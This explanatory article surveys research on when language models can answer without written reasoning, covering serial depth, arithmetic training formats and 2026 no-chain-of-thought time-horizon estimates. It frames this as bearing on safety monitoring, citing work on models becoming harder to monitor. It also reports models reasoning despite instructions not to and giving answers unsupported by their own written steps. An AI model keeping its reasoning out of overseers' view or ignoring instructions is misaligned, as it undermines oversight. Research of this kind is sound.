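# Answering without intermediate steps: when language models can go straight from question to answer, and when they cannot

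## What does it mean for a model to answer without intermediate steps?

A language model answers directly when it writes nothing between the question and the answer. For example, when asked for 47 × 36, it writes only 1,692. It could instead write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Direct answers tend to be right for short sums and familiar facts, and to go wrong more often as a question requires more steps that depend on earlier ones.

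People study direct answers for two reasons. Written steps take time and computing power, so a model that can do without them is cheaper to run. They are also the part of a model's work that a person can read. In the Google DeepMind paper *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) treat the written steps as something to monitor for safety and ask how much a model could work out without them.

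### Tokens, layers and passes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of an Einstein paper. Models also split numbers into tokens, but not all in the same way. According to Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1692 becomes 169 and 2, while Google's Gemini 2.5 appears to give each digit its own token.

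A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. In one textbook's illustration, "all" gets 44% and "the" gets 33% after "So long and thanks for". The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so each token the model writes takes one run.

A language model is a neural network built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes the lists of numbers produced by the layer below (one list for each token in the text), transforms them and passes them up. The weights, numbers that stay fixed once training ends, determine what each layer does. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, a layer can also mix information from earlier tokens into a token's list. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can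 download, has 94 layers and uses all of them for every token, whether that token is "the" or the hardest digit of a long product.

The weights come from training, which begins with next-token prediction on a very large body of text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. If the text above continued with "all", the loss would be −ln 0.44, about 0.8; for a word given 8% it would be about 2.5. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, whatever it predicted earlier. In a line of training text that reads "47 × 36 = 1692", the loss for the answer therefore depends only on the probabilities the model gave to those four digits. The partial products, 1,410 and 282, do not appear in the line.

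Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach models to follow instructions, and reward models for correct results in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Many recent models have learned to write long chains of thought before answering, which the same report credits for much of the recent progress on hard problems.

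### 47 × 36, both ways

A model that writes one digit per token and has to answer 47 × 36 at once must produce the 1 of 1,692 in its first pass. This is easy because 47 is below 50 and 36 is below 40, so the product is below 2,000, and it is clearly above 1,000. The second pass must produce the 6, and a rough estimate is no longer enough. The network has to place the product between 1,600 and 1,699, which takes something close to the whole multiplication, and it has to compute and use any intermediate results within its layers. It may use a method that doesn't involve the familiar partial products, 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282. The last digit is easy again, because 7 × 6 = 42 means the product ends in 2.

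If the model writes 1410 and 282 first, both numbers are already in the text when it gets to the answer. Their sum happens to involve no carrying (0 + 2, 1 + 8, 4 + 2, and the 1 on its own), so each digit of 1692 depends on at most two digits and one small addition. Not counting signs and spaces, the model uses eleven easy passes instead of four.

Writing out an intermediate result helps because it makes the result available to earlier layers. Suppose a model computes the intermediate result 1,410 in layer 60 of 94. Layers 61 to 94 can use it, but the first 60 cannot, either in this pass or in a later one, because each layer receives only what the layer below it has produced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a transformer the chain of thought is the only path from later layers back to earlier ones. Once the model has written 1,410 as text, the number enters the next pass at the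 bottom, and every layer can work on whatever depends on it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in terms of width and depth. A longer question gives the network more positions to work on in parallel, but the computation gets deeper only when the model produces a token and takes it in again.

### Three models that write only "1692"

A bare answer can come from models with very different histories, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

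One kind of model has only ever seen questions and answers. In one experiment in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a six-layer network of about 10.6 million weights from scratch, using only lines such as "128+367=495". The network had never seen a written intermediate step, or even a sentence. When such a model fails, it is natural to suspect that training never led it to a working method.

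The case is different when a model that can reason in writing is told to answer at once. The model has a method that works when it writes out the steps, so a failure suggests that it cannot carry out that method, or find a substitute, without writing. Measurement is also difficult because models do not always follow the instruction. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models not to show any working "under any circumstances", and a third of the answers still ran past 16 tokens.

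Many of the long answers in Ariel and colleagues' study contained real reasoning, which improved accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the long answers that models gave when asked only for the result were right 38.0% of the time. The researchers then forced direct answers to the same questions by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting it off after at most 16 more tokens. Accuracy fell to 17.7%. For Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested on mathematics, writing out the steps seemed to add 2.7 points compared with asking for a direct answer, and 16.0 points compared with forcing one.

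A figure for "direct answers" means little until one knows whether the models were forced to answer directly or only asked to. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could and began each reply with "Answer:", so that the model could do little but continue with the answer. Bie and colleagues only asked, ending their addition questions with "Write just the answer". Beginning the reply for the model has drawbacks of its own, since one model in the panel of Ariel and colleagues gave unusual answers when this was done. But it is becoming hard to avoid, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

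The remaining case is implicit chain of thought, in which a model first trains with the steps written out and then loses them bit by bit until only the question and answer remain. Its output looks just like that of the network that never saw a step, but its training did show it a method. This training does not lengthen its computation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the research group Redwood Research, note that training a model to fold several steps into one pass adds nothing to the depth of that pass.

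### Several digits, several passes

A model can take several forward passes to answer directly. A four-token answer takes four passes, and the later ones can use the tokens already produced. For numerical answers, how much this helps depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens and on which digit comes first.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses the sum 147 + 255 = 402. The hundreds digits add up to 3, but the answer starts with 4, because 7 + 5 = 12 carries 1 to the tens, and 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 carries 1 to the hundreds. A model that writes from left to right therefore has to use the last digits of the question to get the first digit of the answer. The second digit is easier. Once the 4 is written, the model can infer that the tens column added up to at least 10. Since 4 + 5 is only 9, the total must be exactly 10, so the next digit is 0. Of the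 models the paper tests, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit at a time and can use the earlier digit in this way. Llama-3-8B writes 402 as a single token, so it has to work out all three digits in one pass.

Tokens of several digits can also make written steps awkward. If a tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, 1410 becomes 141 and 0 while 282 stays whole, so the tokens of the two numbers don't line up by place value when the model adds them. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 adds long numbers more accurately when the digit count is a multiple of three, and that most of its mistakes look like sums in which one number was shifted to the left or right.

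Carries run from right to left, so Lee and colleagues tried having a small network write its answers in that direction. Trained on ordinary three-digit sums, the network levelled off a little above 85% accuracy, even with 10,000 examples. Trained on the same sums with the answer reversed, so that 128+367 gives 594, it reached practically 100%. They argue that a procedure that writes the leading digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start, whereas one that begins with the units needs only two digits and a carry at each place.

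The same argument applies to multiplication, where the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, while the first digit depends on every carry. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports that reversing the product and padding all numbers with zeros to the same length allowed accurate multiplication of numbers of up to 15 digits, whereas training with the ordinary format had run into trouble at four digits. These reversed answers contain no intermediate steps, so they still count as direct, but each digit partly serves as a written step because the model can read it in the next pass.

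In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small networks trained to add four numbers learned the leading digit first and the units last, the reverse of how a child learns, whatever order the digits of the answer came in. This finding concerns the order of learning and doesn't contradict the gain in final accuracy, but it does suggest that the network doesn't start out with the simple rule of adding two digits and a carry.

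### The size of a task and its serial depth

The size of a task is the total amount of work in it. Its serial depth is the number of steps that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. A network that does many computations in parallel can handle size much more easily than depth.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is a large computation, but much of it can be done in parallel. It involves sixteen products of single digits. A person works through them one after another, but none depends on the result of another, so a network can compute them all in the same layer. Adding them up takes longer, but if each round can include any amount of parallel work, the number of rounds needed for the whole multiplication grows only with the logarithm of the length of the numbers.

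A chain of seven operations, such as ((((((5 + 3) × 7) − 4) × 6) + 9) × 2) − 8, is an example of a deep problem. It involves far less arithmetic than a four-digit multiplication, but each operation after the first needs the result of the one before it. Baherwani and colleagues gave both kinds of problem to Qwen3.5-397B and allowed no written steps. With ten solved examples in the prompt, it got 90.6% of the four-digit products right. On chains of five to seven operations, it scored close to zero. Depth may not explain the whole gap, since the two tasks may differ in other ways that matter, but the amount of arithmetic can hardly explain any of it.

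Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but it can be done in three rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one is left. The task is therefore less deep than the chain above, though it looks just as serial. To account for such shortcuts, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's depth as the fewest sequential steps in which any circuit of reasonable size can solve it, where a circuit is a network of elementary operations. Most theorists believe, but nobody has proved, that some manageable problems cannot be solved in a few sequential steps by any such circuit.

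The depth available in one pass depends mainly on the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues found that their measure of this depth closely follows the layer count in most open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, can increase this depth much faster.

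## What happens when a model is trained only on questions and final answers?

Researchers usually study this by training the same model twice on the same problems, once with the working written out before each answer and once with the answer alone. The model trained only on answers can do very well on short tasks at the problem sizes it was trained on. It rarely does well on larger problems, and it gets worse as the answer depends on more steps in a row. The model trained with written steps does better in nearly every case, but it also has trouble with larger problems, and the steps help only if they are small enough.

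### Word problems, polynomials and programs

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) reports an early comparison. It introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The steps give 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 6 each, and each number is calculated from the one before. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights on 7,500 of these problems. When the model wrote a full solution first, it got 20.6% of the test problems right. When they fine-tuned it to give only the final number, it got 5.2%.

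A calculator may account for some of that gap. Cobbe and colleagues marked the calculations in the written solutions so that a calculator could fill in the results at test time. A bare answer contains no calculations to mark, so the model that wrote out its steps probably had help with arithmetic that the other model lacked.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, ran the same kind of comparison without a calculator, on pretrained Google models of up to 137 billion weights. They called the written working a scratchpad. For the polynomial −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, it lists the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) before the total. For a Python program, it lists each line as the program executes it, with the values of the variables at that point. The fine-tuned models scored as follows:

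| Task | Model | Training data | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 8 billion weights | 10,000 polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Short artificial programs | 137 billion weights | 400 programs | 20% | 41.5% |
| Programs written by people | 137 billion weights | 374 problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Programs written by people | 137 billion weights | the same, plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |

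The third row is a weak exception. The test had only 212 problems, of which the model without steps solved about 22 and the model with steps about 11. A problem counted as solved only if the model got the output right for all three test inputs. If each input counts separately, the model with steps was slightly ahead even here, at 24.6% against 22.0%. In the last row, extra data more than tripled the score with steps but halved the score without them. It is not clear why more examples lowered that score.

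The advantage of training with intermediate steps seems to come from having the steps on the page when the model answers, rather than from the extra information they add to the training data. Nye and colleagues tested this for addition by taking a model already trained with a scratchpad and training it further to give sums directly. It did no better than a model that had never trained on any steps.

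### Counting the examples that addition needs

Models trained on large amounts of general text learn to do simple sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four such models, including LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions right with no extra training in arithmetic. It is hard to say how many examples they needed, but Lee and colleagues could count the examples for their small network because they trained it only on sums.

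That network could learn three-digit addition from reversed answers alone, but it needed fewer examples when the training data wrote out the steps. With a short format that records the digit and carry for each column (for 128 + 367, 5 carry 1, then 9 carry 0, then 4 carry 0), it reached 100% accuracy after 2,000 examples. With a longer format that spells out every operation, it needed only 1,000. Lee and colleagues give two different figures for reversed answers, about 2,500 examples in one part of the paper and more than 4,000 in another.

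The formats rank differently when compared by amount of training text instead of number of examples. An ordinary sum takes 13 tokens, a reversed one 15, one with short steps 64 and one with long steps 281. The long format therefore needed about 281,000 tokens of training text and the short one about 128,000, while 4,000 reversed sums come to 60,000. After training on 10,000 ordinary sums, or 130,000 tokens, the network still got about one sum in seven wrong.

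The answer-only network learned a fairly general way to add numbers of the sizes it had trained on, rather than just memorising its sums. When the researchers removed up to 500 of the possible numbers from the training data, the network added those numbers about as well as the others.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3 on 1,000 sums each. Davinci, the largest, got 34% right with ordinary answers, 80.9% with reversed answers, 88.7% with short steps and 99.5% with long ones. Ada, the smallest, got 0.3% with ordinary answers and 99.8% with long steps. On subtraction, Davinci got 84.8% with ordinary answers but only 15.4% with short steps, and again got 99.5% with long steps. The researchers suggest that a model with a lot of practice in ordinary notation has to unlearn it before an unfamiliar format can help.

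### Problems larger than the ones in training

Multiplication is a harder test. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used it to see how models handle problem sizes not seen in training. They describe a problem as a computation graph, a diagram in which each node is a value and the arrows show which values are used to compute others. The graph for 7 × 49 starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. The next values are 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28, which don't depend on each other. The 63 gives the final digit 3 and a carry of 6. Adding the carry to 28 gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

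The reasoning depth of a graph is the length of its longest path, which here is four steps (63, 6, 34, 343). Its average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 9/4. Dziri and colleagues measure the depth of one method, the long multiplication taught in school, whereas the serial depth of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is not tied to one method.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications with answers only. These covered all the smaller sizes, up to three digits by three and four digits by two, except for a fifth of the problems, which they held back for checking and testing. The model was close to perfect on held-back problems of these sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

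Dziri and colleagues trained the model for 420,000 steps, about 60 passes over the data, at a cost of $50,000, but its accuracy on the larger problems did not improve. Neural networks sometimes show grokking, a late jump in accuracy on new problems long after they have fitted their training data. Dziri and colleagues don't rule out that grokking would come with still more training, but they think it would be too expensive to be useful.

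Training on written steps did not fix the failure on larger problems either. A GPT-3 model trained on long multiplication with all the working was again nearly perfect on the trained sizes, up to three digits by two, and failed on anything larger. The researchers also trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on 90 million answer-only examples of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit. It failed even on three-digit products, which were within its training range. The good results on trained sizes therefore seem to depend on what the model has before this training, such as its size or its pretraining.

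The wrong answers were often partly right. To predict which digits a model could get from surface patterns, Dziri and colleagues computed the relative information gain,

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, Y is a digit of the answer and X is some of the digits in the question. A value of 1 means that X settles Y, and 0 means that it is no help. For two four-digit factors, their last digits settle the last digit of the product (1.00), and their first digits go a long way towards the first digit (0.79). But the first digits help very little with the second digit of the product (0.09), and the last digits help very little with the one before the last (0.10). The models did learn such patterns, including the number of zeros at the end, so they could get both ends of a product right without doing the multiplication.

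Addition has a similar boundary. Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion weights on sums of one to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. The answer-only models failed the longer sums completely and did poorly even on the trained lengths. With a scratchpad, accuracy on the longer sums rose steadily with the size of the model. Lee and colleagues had less success with their small networks, which struggled beyond the trained lengths and even with a length missing from the middle of the range. Answer-only training also needed more examples as the sums grew from five digits to seven and ten, while the other formats needed about the same number. A network that could add three-digit numbers lost that ability when they trained it only on four-digit sums in the ordinary format.

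It is unclear how much written steps help models solve longer problems. Results with steps range from steady improvement (Nye and colleagues) to complete failure (Dziri and colleagues), and the studies used different models, tasks and formats. One likely obstacle, according to *Boule or Baguette* (2026), is that longer problems need more written steps and transformers struggle with very long texts.

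Answer-only accuracy now collapses on harder problems than it did in 2023. That year, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplication problems right without special training. Most of the models that Baherwani and colleagues considered in 2026 get more than 90% of them right without writing any steps.

### One step that is too large

Dziri and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why models get long problems wrong even when they write out their working. If a problem takes n independent steps and each goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of getting them all right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, that is 74% for 30 steps and 37% for 100. They conclude that transformers will fail quickly as problems grow. But this depends heavily on the error rate, since at 0.01% the chance is still 99% for 100 steps. They also assume that a model recovers from a mistake only by luck, which need not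 hold for a model that rechecks its working.

In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) split the multiplication of a four- to six-digit number by a single digit into four skills: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out the digit at a given position, and attaching a digit to the left of a number. They trained Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, on the skills in stages, and then on 1,800 complete worked multiplications. By the end of the staged training, the model was at least 99% accurate on each skill. Its accuracy on the whole task was 42.1%.

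The worked example for 5,847 × 2 takes six or seven small operations per digit, so a five-digit number needs about thirty. If the model got each operation right 99% of the time, it would get all thirty right 74% of the time. Its actual result was near 42%, which implies about 97% accuracy per operation, so it was probably less reliable at a skill within a long calculation than at the same skill by itself. It also tended to stop early, and the researchers had to prompt it repeatedly to continue.

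The same model got 13.5% when it trained on the full task without the preparatory stages. The full-task examples contained written reasoning, so when Ben Slama and Armetta describe this training as "without intermediate steps", they may only mean that they left out the four skills, not that the model saw only questions and final answers. The study is better evidence for practicing the parts of the task than for written steps.

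A bigger problem arises when one step is much harder than the rest. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained six-layer networks first on Wikipedia text and then on worked arithmetic. For 983 × 43, one of them wrote all six partial products correctly: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. The format then required it to write their total at once, with no running sum, and it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. The best version got 11.2% of 1,000 test multiplications right.

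The line with the total is a small answer-only problem inside a longer solution. Every step of written working is a direct answer like this, and if one is too hard, everything after it goes wrong. Kasliwal's division results fit this explanation. In the first format, the network had to guess large parts of the quotient, and it got 4% to 20% of the division problems right in most of the longer training runs. With school long division, where each line handles one digit, it solved 86.7% of 300 problems with a single-digit divisor. Two-digit divisors make each line harder, and the same network solved only 9.4% of those problems.

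Kasliwal attributes the failed sum to the network's six layers. That may be right, but the study doesn't test it by having the network write running totals. Numbers can be added in pairs, so the network may have had enough layers but not learned to use them this way. The results are also uncertain because each setup had only one training run, the software picked answer tokens partly at random, and there was no answer-only model for comparison. The networks got 99.2% of sums of up to three digits right but none of the 486 four-digit sums. Length may not be the only cause of that failure, because the tokenizer splits four-digit numbers irregularly.

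Lee and colleagues had already seen the same thing with subtraction. One of their scratchpads began by comparing the two numbers and swapping them if the second was larger. Most of its errors came from the comparison, and it did much worse than a scratchpad that subtracted column by column and worked out the sign at the end. For sines and square roots, the steps helped little because they involved powers and divisions that are not much easier than the original problem. After 1,000 training examples, Davinci got 85.5% of sines right to within 0.005 when trained on answers alone and 72.8% when trained with steps.

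### Whether the model uses its own working

Even when a model is trained to write out its steps, a correct answer doesn't always come from correct steps. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to multiply with written steps, then tested it on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size they had left out of that training. Of its correct answers, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the steps. They suspect that the model had seen many of these products in its earlier training. Pengmei (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found something similar in transformers trained from scratch on logical puzzles. Early in training, the models often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting their written steps. Their answers and steps became consistent only later.

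Lee and colleagues went further and replaced the digits and carries in the steps with random ones, leaving the final answers correct. The network needed more examples but still learned to add perfectly, apparently by learning to ignore the steps. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), replacing the steps with dots made accuracy fall dramatically. The two results may not conflict, because three-digit addition is shallow enough to do without written steps, while deepest path, one of the two tasks in the 2026 paper, needs long working. Across ten training runs per setup, written steps almost always helped that paper's networks on kinds of problem left out of the training data.

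Pengmei trained the same transformers with and without written steps on tasks of increasing complexity. The steps made the models generalise sooner, but the models still did not learn the hardest tasks, such as finding the items that two lists have in common.

Most real training data mixes worked solutions with bare answers, and the proportion matters. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on multiplications in which a chosen share of the examples included the full school method and the rest only the question and answer. When every example included the working, the models quickly learned to multiply correctly. When only 10% or 25% did, they got almost nothing right, at least when the software always picked the likeliest next token. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results,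 raised accuracy from about zero to 100%. Presumably the models had already learned the method from the few worked examples, but went straight to the answer because most of their training data did.

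## How much can the strongest models answer at once today?

In 2026 the strongest models give correct direct answers to many problems that would take a person several minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gets nearly every four-digit multiplication right without writing anything first, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solves about three quarters of a set of school competition problems that way. Most other models do much worse. A model that is almost perfect on one kind of problem can also fail most of the time on another.

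### Large products and long chains

Baherwani and colleagues gave thirteen models the same 1,000 four-digit multiplications and 1,000 chains of arithmetic. Each chain nests five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, whole-number division and remainders. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, which equals 6 because 15 mod 7, the remainder, is 1. They put ten solved examples in each prompt and told the model to reply with only the number.

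| Model | Four-digit products | Chains of five to seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.2* | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 13.6% |
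| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 11.0% |

An asterisk marks a model whose reply the researchers could not begin with "Answer:".

A model's skill at one task is a poor predictor of its skill at the other. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scores 20 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the products and 22 points lower on the chains. Qwen3.5-397B has the best score on the products but gets fewer than one chain in five right. This fits the difference between size and serial depth, since the products are large but shallow and the chains are small but deep. The fit isn't perfect, because the numbers can grow along a chain, which makes some of the later multiplications large too.

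GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table that does better on the chains than on the products, and it is nearly perfect on both. GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same company, got a third of the products and less than a quarter of the chains right. So five to seven dependent operations are too many for most of these models to handle in a direct answer, but not for all of them.

Qwen3.5-397B scores higher in the table than the 90.6% on products and near zero on chains given earlier for the same problems. The researchers hosted the model themselves for those earlier results, but for the table they used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. They can't control how those companies run a model, and they warn against reading the table as a ranking.

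The ten solved examples also affect accuracy. Without them, the copy of Qwen3.5-397B that the researchers hosted got none of the products right. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to multiply, so the failure was probably due more to the form of its replies than to its arithmetic. The examples helped Qwen3-235B less, raising its accuracy from 57.3% to 70.3%.

### How far to trust the starred scores

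When a model reasoned in writing despite the instruction, the researchers discarded its reply. This happened mostly on harder problems, so the remaining set has too many easy ones and these scores are too high. Starting the model's reply for it with "Answer:" largely prevents written reasoning, but the companies behind GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 don't let users do this.

The researchers tested Opus 4.5 both ways, which shows how large the effect can be. The tests used the arithmetic chains with filler tokens, meaningless text before the answer that raises some models' scores. When Opus 4.5 had to produce the filler itself, it reasoned openly in 61.1% of its replies, and 67.4% of the remaining answers were right. When the researchers began the reply for it, it reasoned in fewer than 1% of replies and scored 57% to 58%.

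The margins of error in the table's source roughly show how many answers were counted for the starred models. If a share p of n answers is right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so n is p(1 − p) divided by the square of the standard error. Opus 4.6 scored 61.7% on the chains with a standard error of 2.4 points, which means that only about 400 of its 1,000 answers were counted. Its true score on all 1,000 is probably a good deal lower. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives at least about 890 answers. Even if it had got every discarded chain wrong, it would still have scored close to 89%.

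Baherwani and colleagues also state that five-digit multiplication exceeds what frontier models can do without written steps. They mention this while describing the tasks, without specifying how far accuracy falls or for which models. Two models are close to perfect at four digits, so their limit may differ from that of the other eleven.

### Competition problems

Arithmetic tests specify what to compute, but competition mathematics also requires the model to find the method. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested models on competition problems without letting them write intermediate steps.

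The first difficulty was finding problems whose answers the models hadn't memorised. Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without intermediate steps on well-known collections, including past papers of the AIME, an American invitational exam for strong high-school students. Its accuracy also didn't depend on how hard the problems were, though it should fall on harder problems if a model is working out the answers rather than remembering them.

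Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, therefore put together 907 problems from less familiar sources. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, a competition for American middle schools, and about 250 from Hungarian high-school competitions. About 40 come from a university-run tournament held after the model's training data ended. In each group, the success rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder. He still thinks most of the problems appear somewhere in the training data, though probably not next to their answers. He doesn't post the set publicly.

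Opus 4.5 answered 45% of the 907 problems correctly without reasoning first, and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning, it got 97.6% of the easier problems right, so wrong reference answers can explain only a small part of the failures. Repeating the question or adding filler tokens raised the score without reasoning to only 51%.

### Measuring problems in minutes

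Percentages depend on how hard the chosen problems are. To get a figure that depends less on the choice, Greenblatt borrowed the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation organisation METR developed for long software tasks. It starts from the time t that a person needs for each problem. A curve then gives the probability that the model solves a problem of that length:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number b describes how quickly success falls as problems get longer. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes when answering at once, and that the horizon doubled every nine months across successive models.

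The human solving times are estimates from the model being tested. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on, how long a median AIME participant would take on each problem, rather than timing people. If the model overestimates all the times by the same factor, the horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. It would be worse if the model gave long times to problems it finds hard itself, because the curve would then look cleaner than it should.

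Opus 4.5 also produced the difficulty ratings used in the check for memorised answers. Its ratings showed no link between difficulty and success on the well-known collections. This is somewhat reassuring, because a link should have appeared there too if the ratings only reflected the model's own failures. Greenblatt considers the times roughly reasonable but would prefer to correct them with measurements of people.

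### GPT-6 Astra

If the horizon had kept doubling every nine months, it would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute tested that model for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the institute's tests had reached about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and strong students solve problems faster than the median AIME participant.

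*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a LessWrong post, compares the model with GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of tests, 31 of which need only a very short answer. The researchers ran Astra at low reasoning effort with a special prompt, and checked that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens in 71,000 replies. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets. The table gives the share of correct direct answers on some of these sets.

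| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
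| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

The competition set has 897 problems and appears to be Greenblatt's. GPT-5.5 did no better on it than Opus 4.5 did in his test, although GPT-5.5 is far ahead on chains of arithmetic. The prompts differed, so a difference of a few points means little. Still, reliable arithmetic, even several operations deep, doesn't seem to help a model much with problems that also need a plan.

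Astra's gains are just as uneven. It went from 1% to 55% on the harder grid puzzles but only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku. People solve Sudoku and KenKen through long runs of eliminations, each depending on earlier ones, which may be why these puzzles remain hard to answer at once. This explanation fits crosswords less well.

This unevenness makes it difficult to give Astra a single time horizon. The researchers first fitted the curve to the 31 short-answer tests and got 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper end. The value of b was only 0.28, which means a problem has to take a person 150 times as long for Astra's success to drop from 80% to 50%. This is because Astra gets nearly everything right on ten of the tests, and the suite has few tests long enough for it to fail.

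They then added ten imaginary tests with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead left out the tests on which Astra is nearly perfect, the horizon was 9 minutes, which is probably too low because the exclusion removes the model's best results. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

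A reader commented that the estimate depends mostly on the imaginary failures. From the real data alone, the reader would conclude only that Astra's horizon is above 8 minutes, and wouldn't have been surprised if it solved more than half of the problems that take people two to four hours. The researchers replied that, given how badly Astra does on some short tests, it would be odd if there were no long tests it fails. Both points seem right. Changing the number and length of the imaginary tests moves the middle estimate from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, so the upper end of the range rests largely on an assumption, while the lower end hardly changes.

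*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems at 15 minutes by one method and 24 minutes (range 17 to 41) by another. The paper also cites an AI Security Institute figure of 30 minutes for mathematics, below the 40 in the later news report. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

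A model's 50% horizon is longer than the tasks it can do dependably. With the imaginary tests included, Astra's horizon for 80% success is 1.5 minutes, about a twelfth of its 50% horizon.

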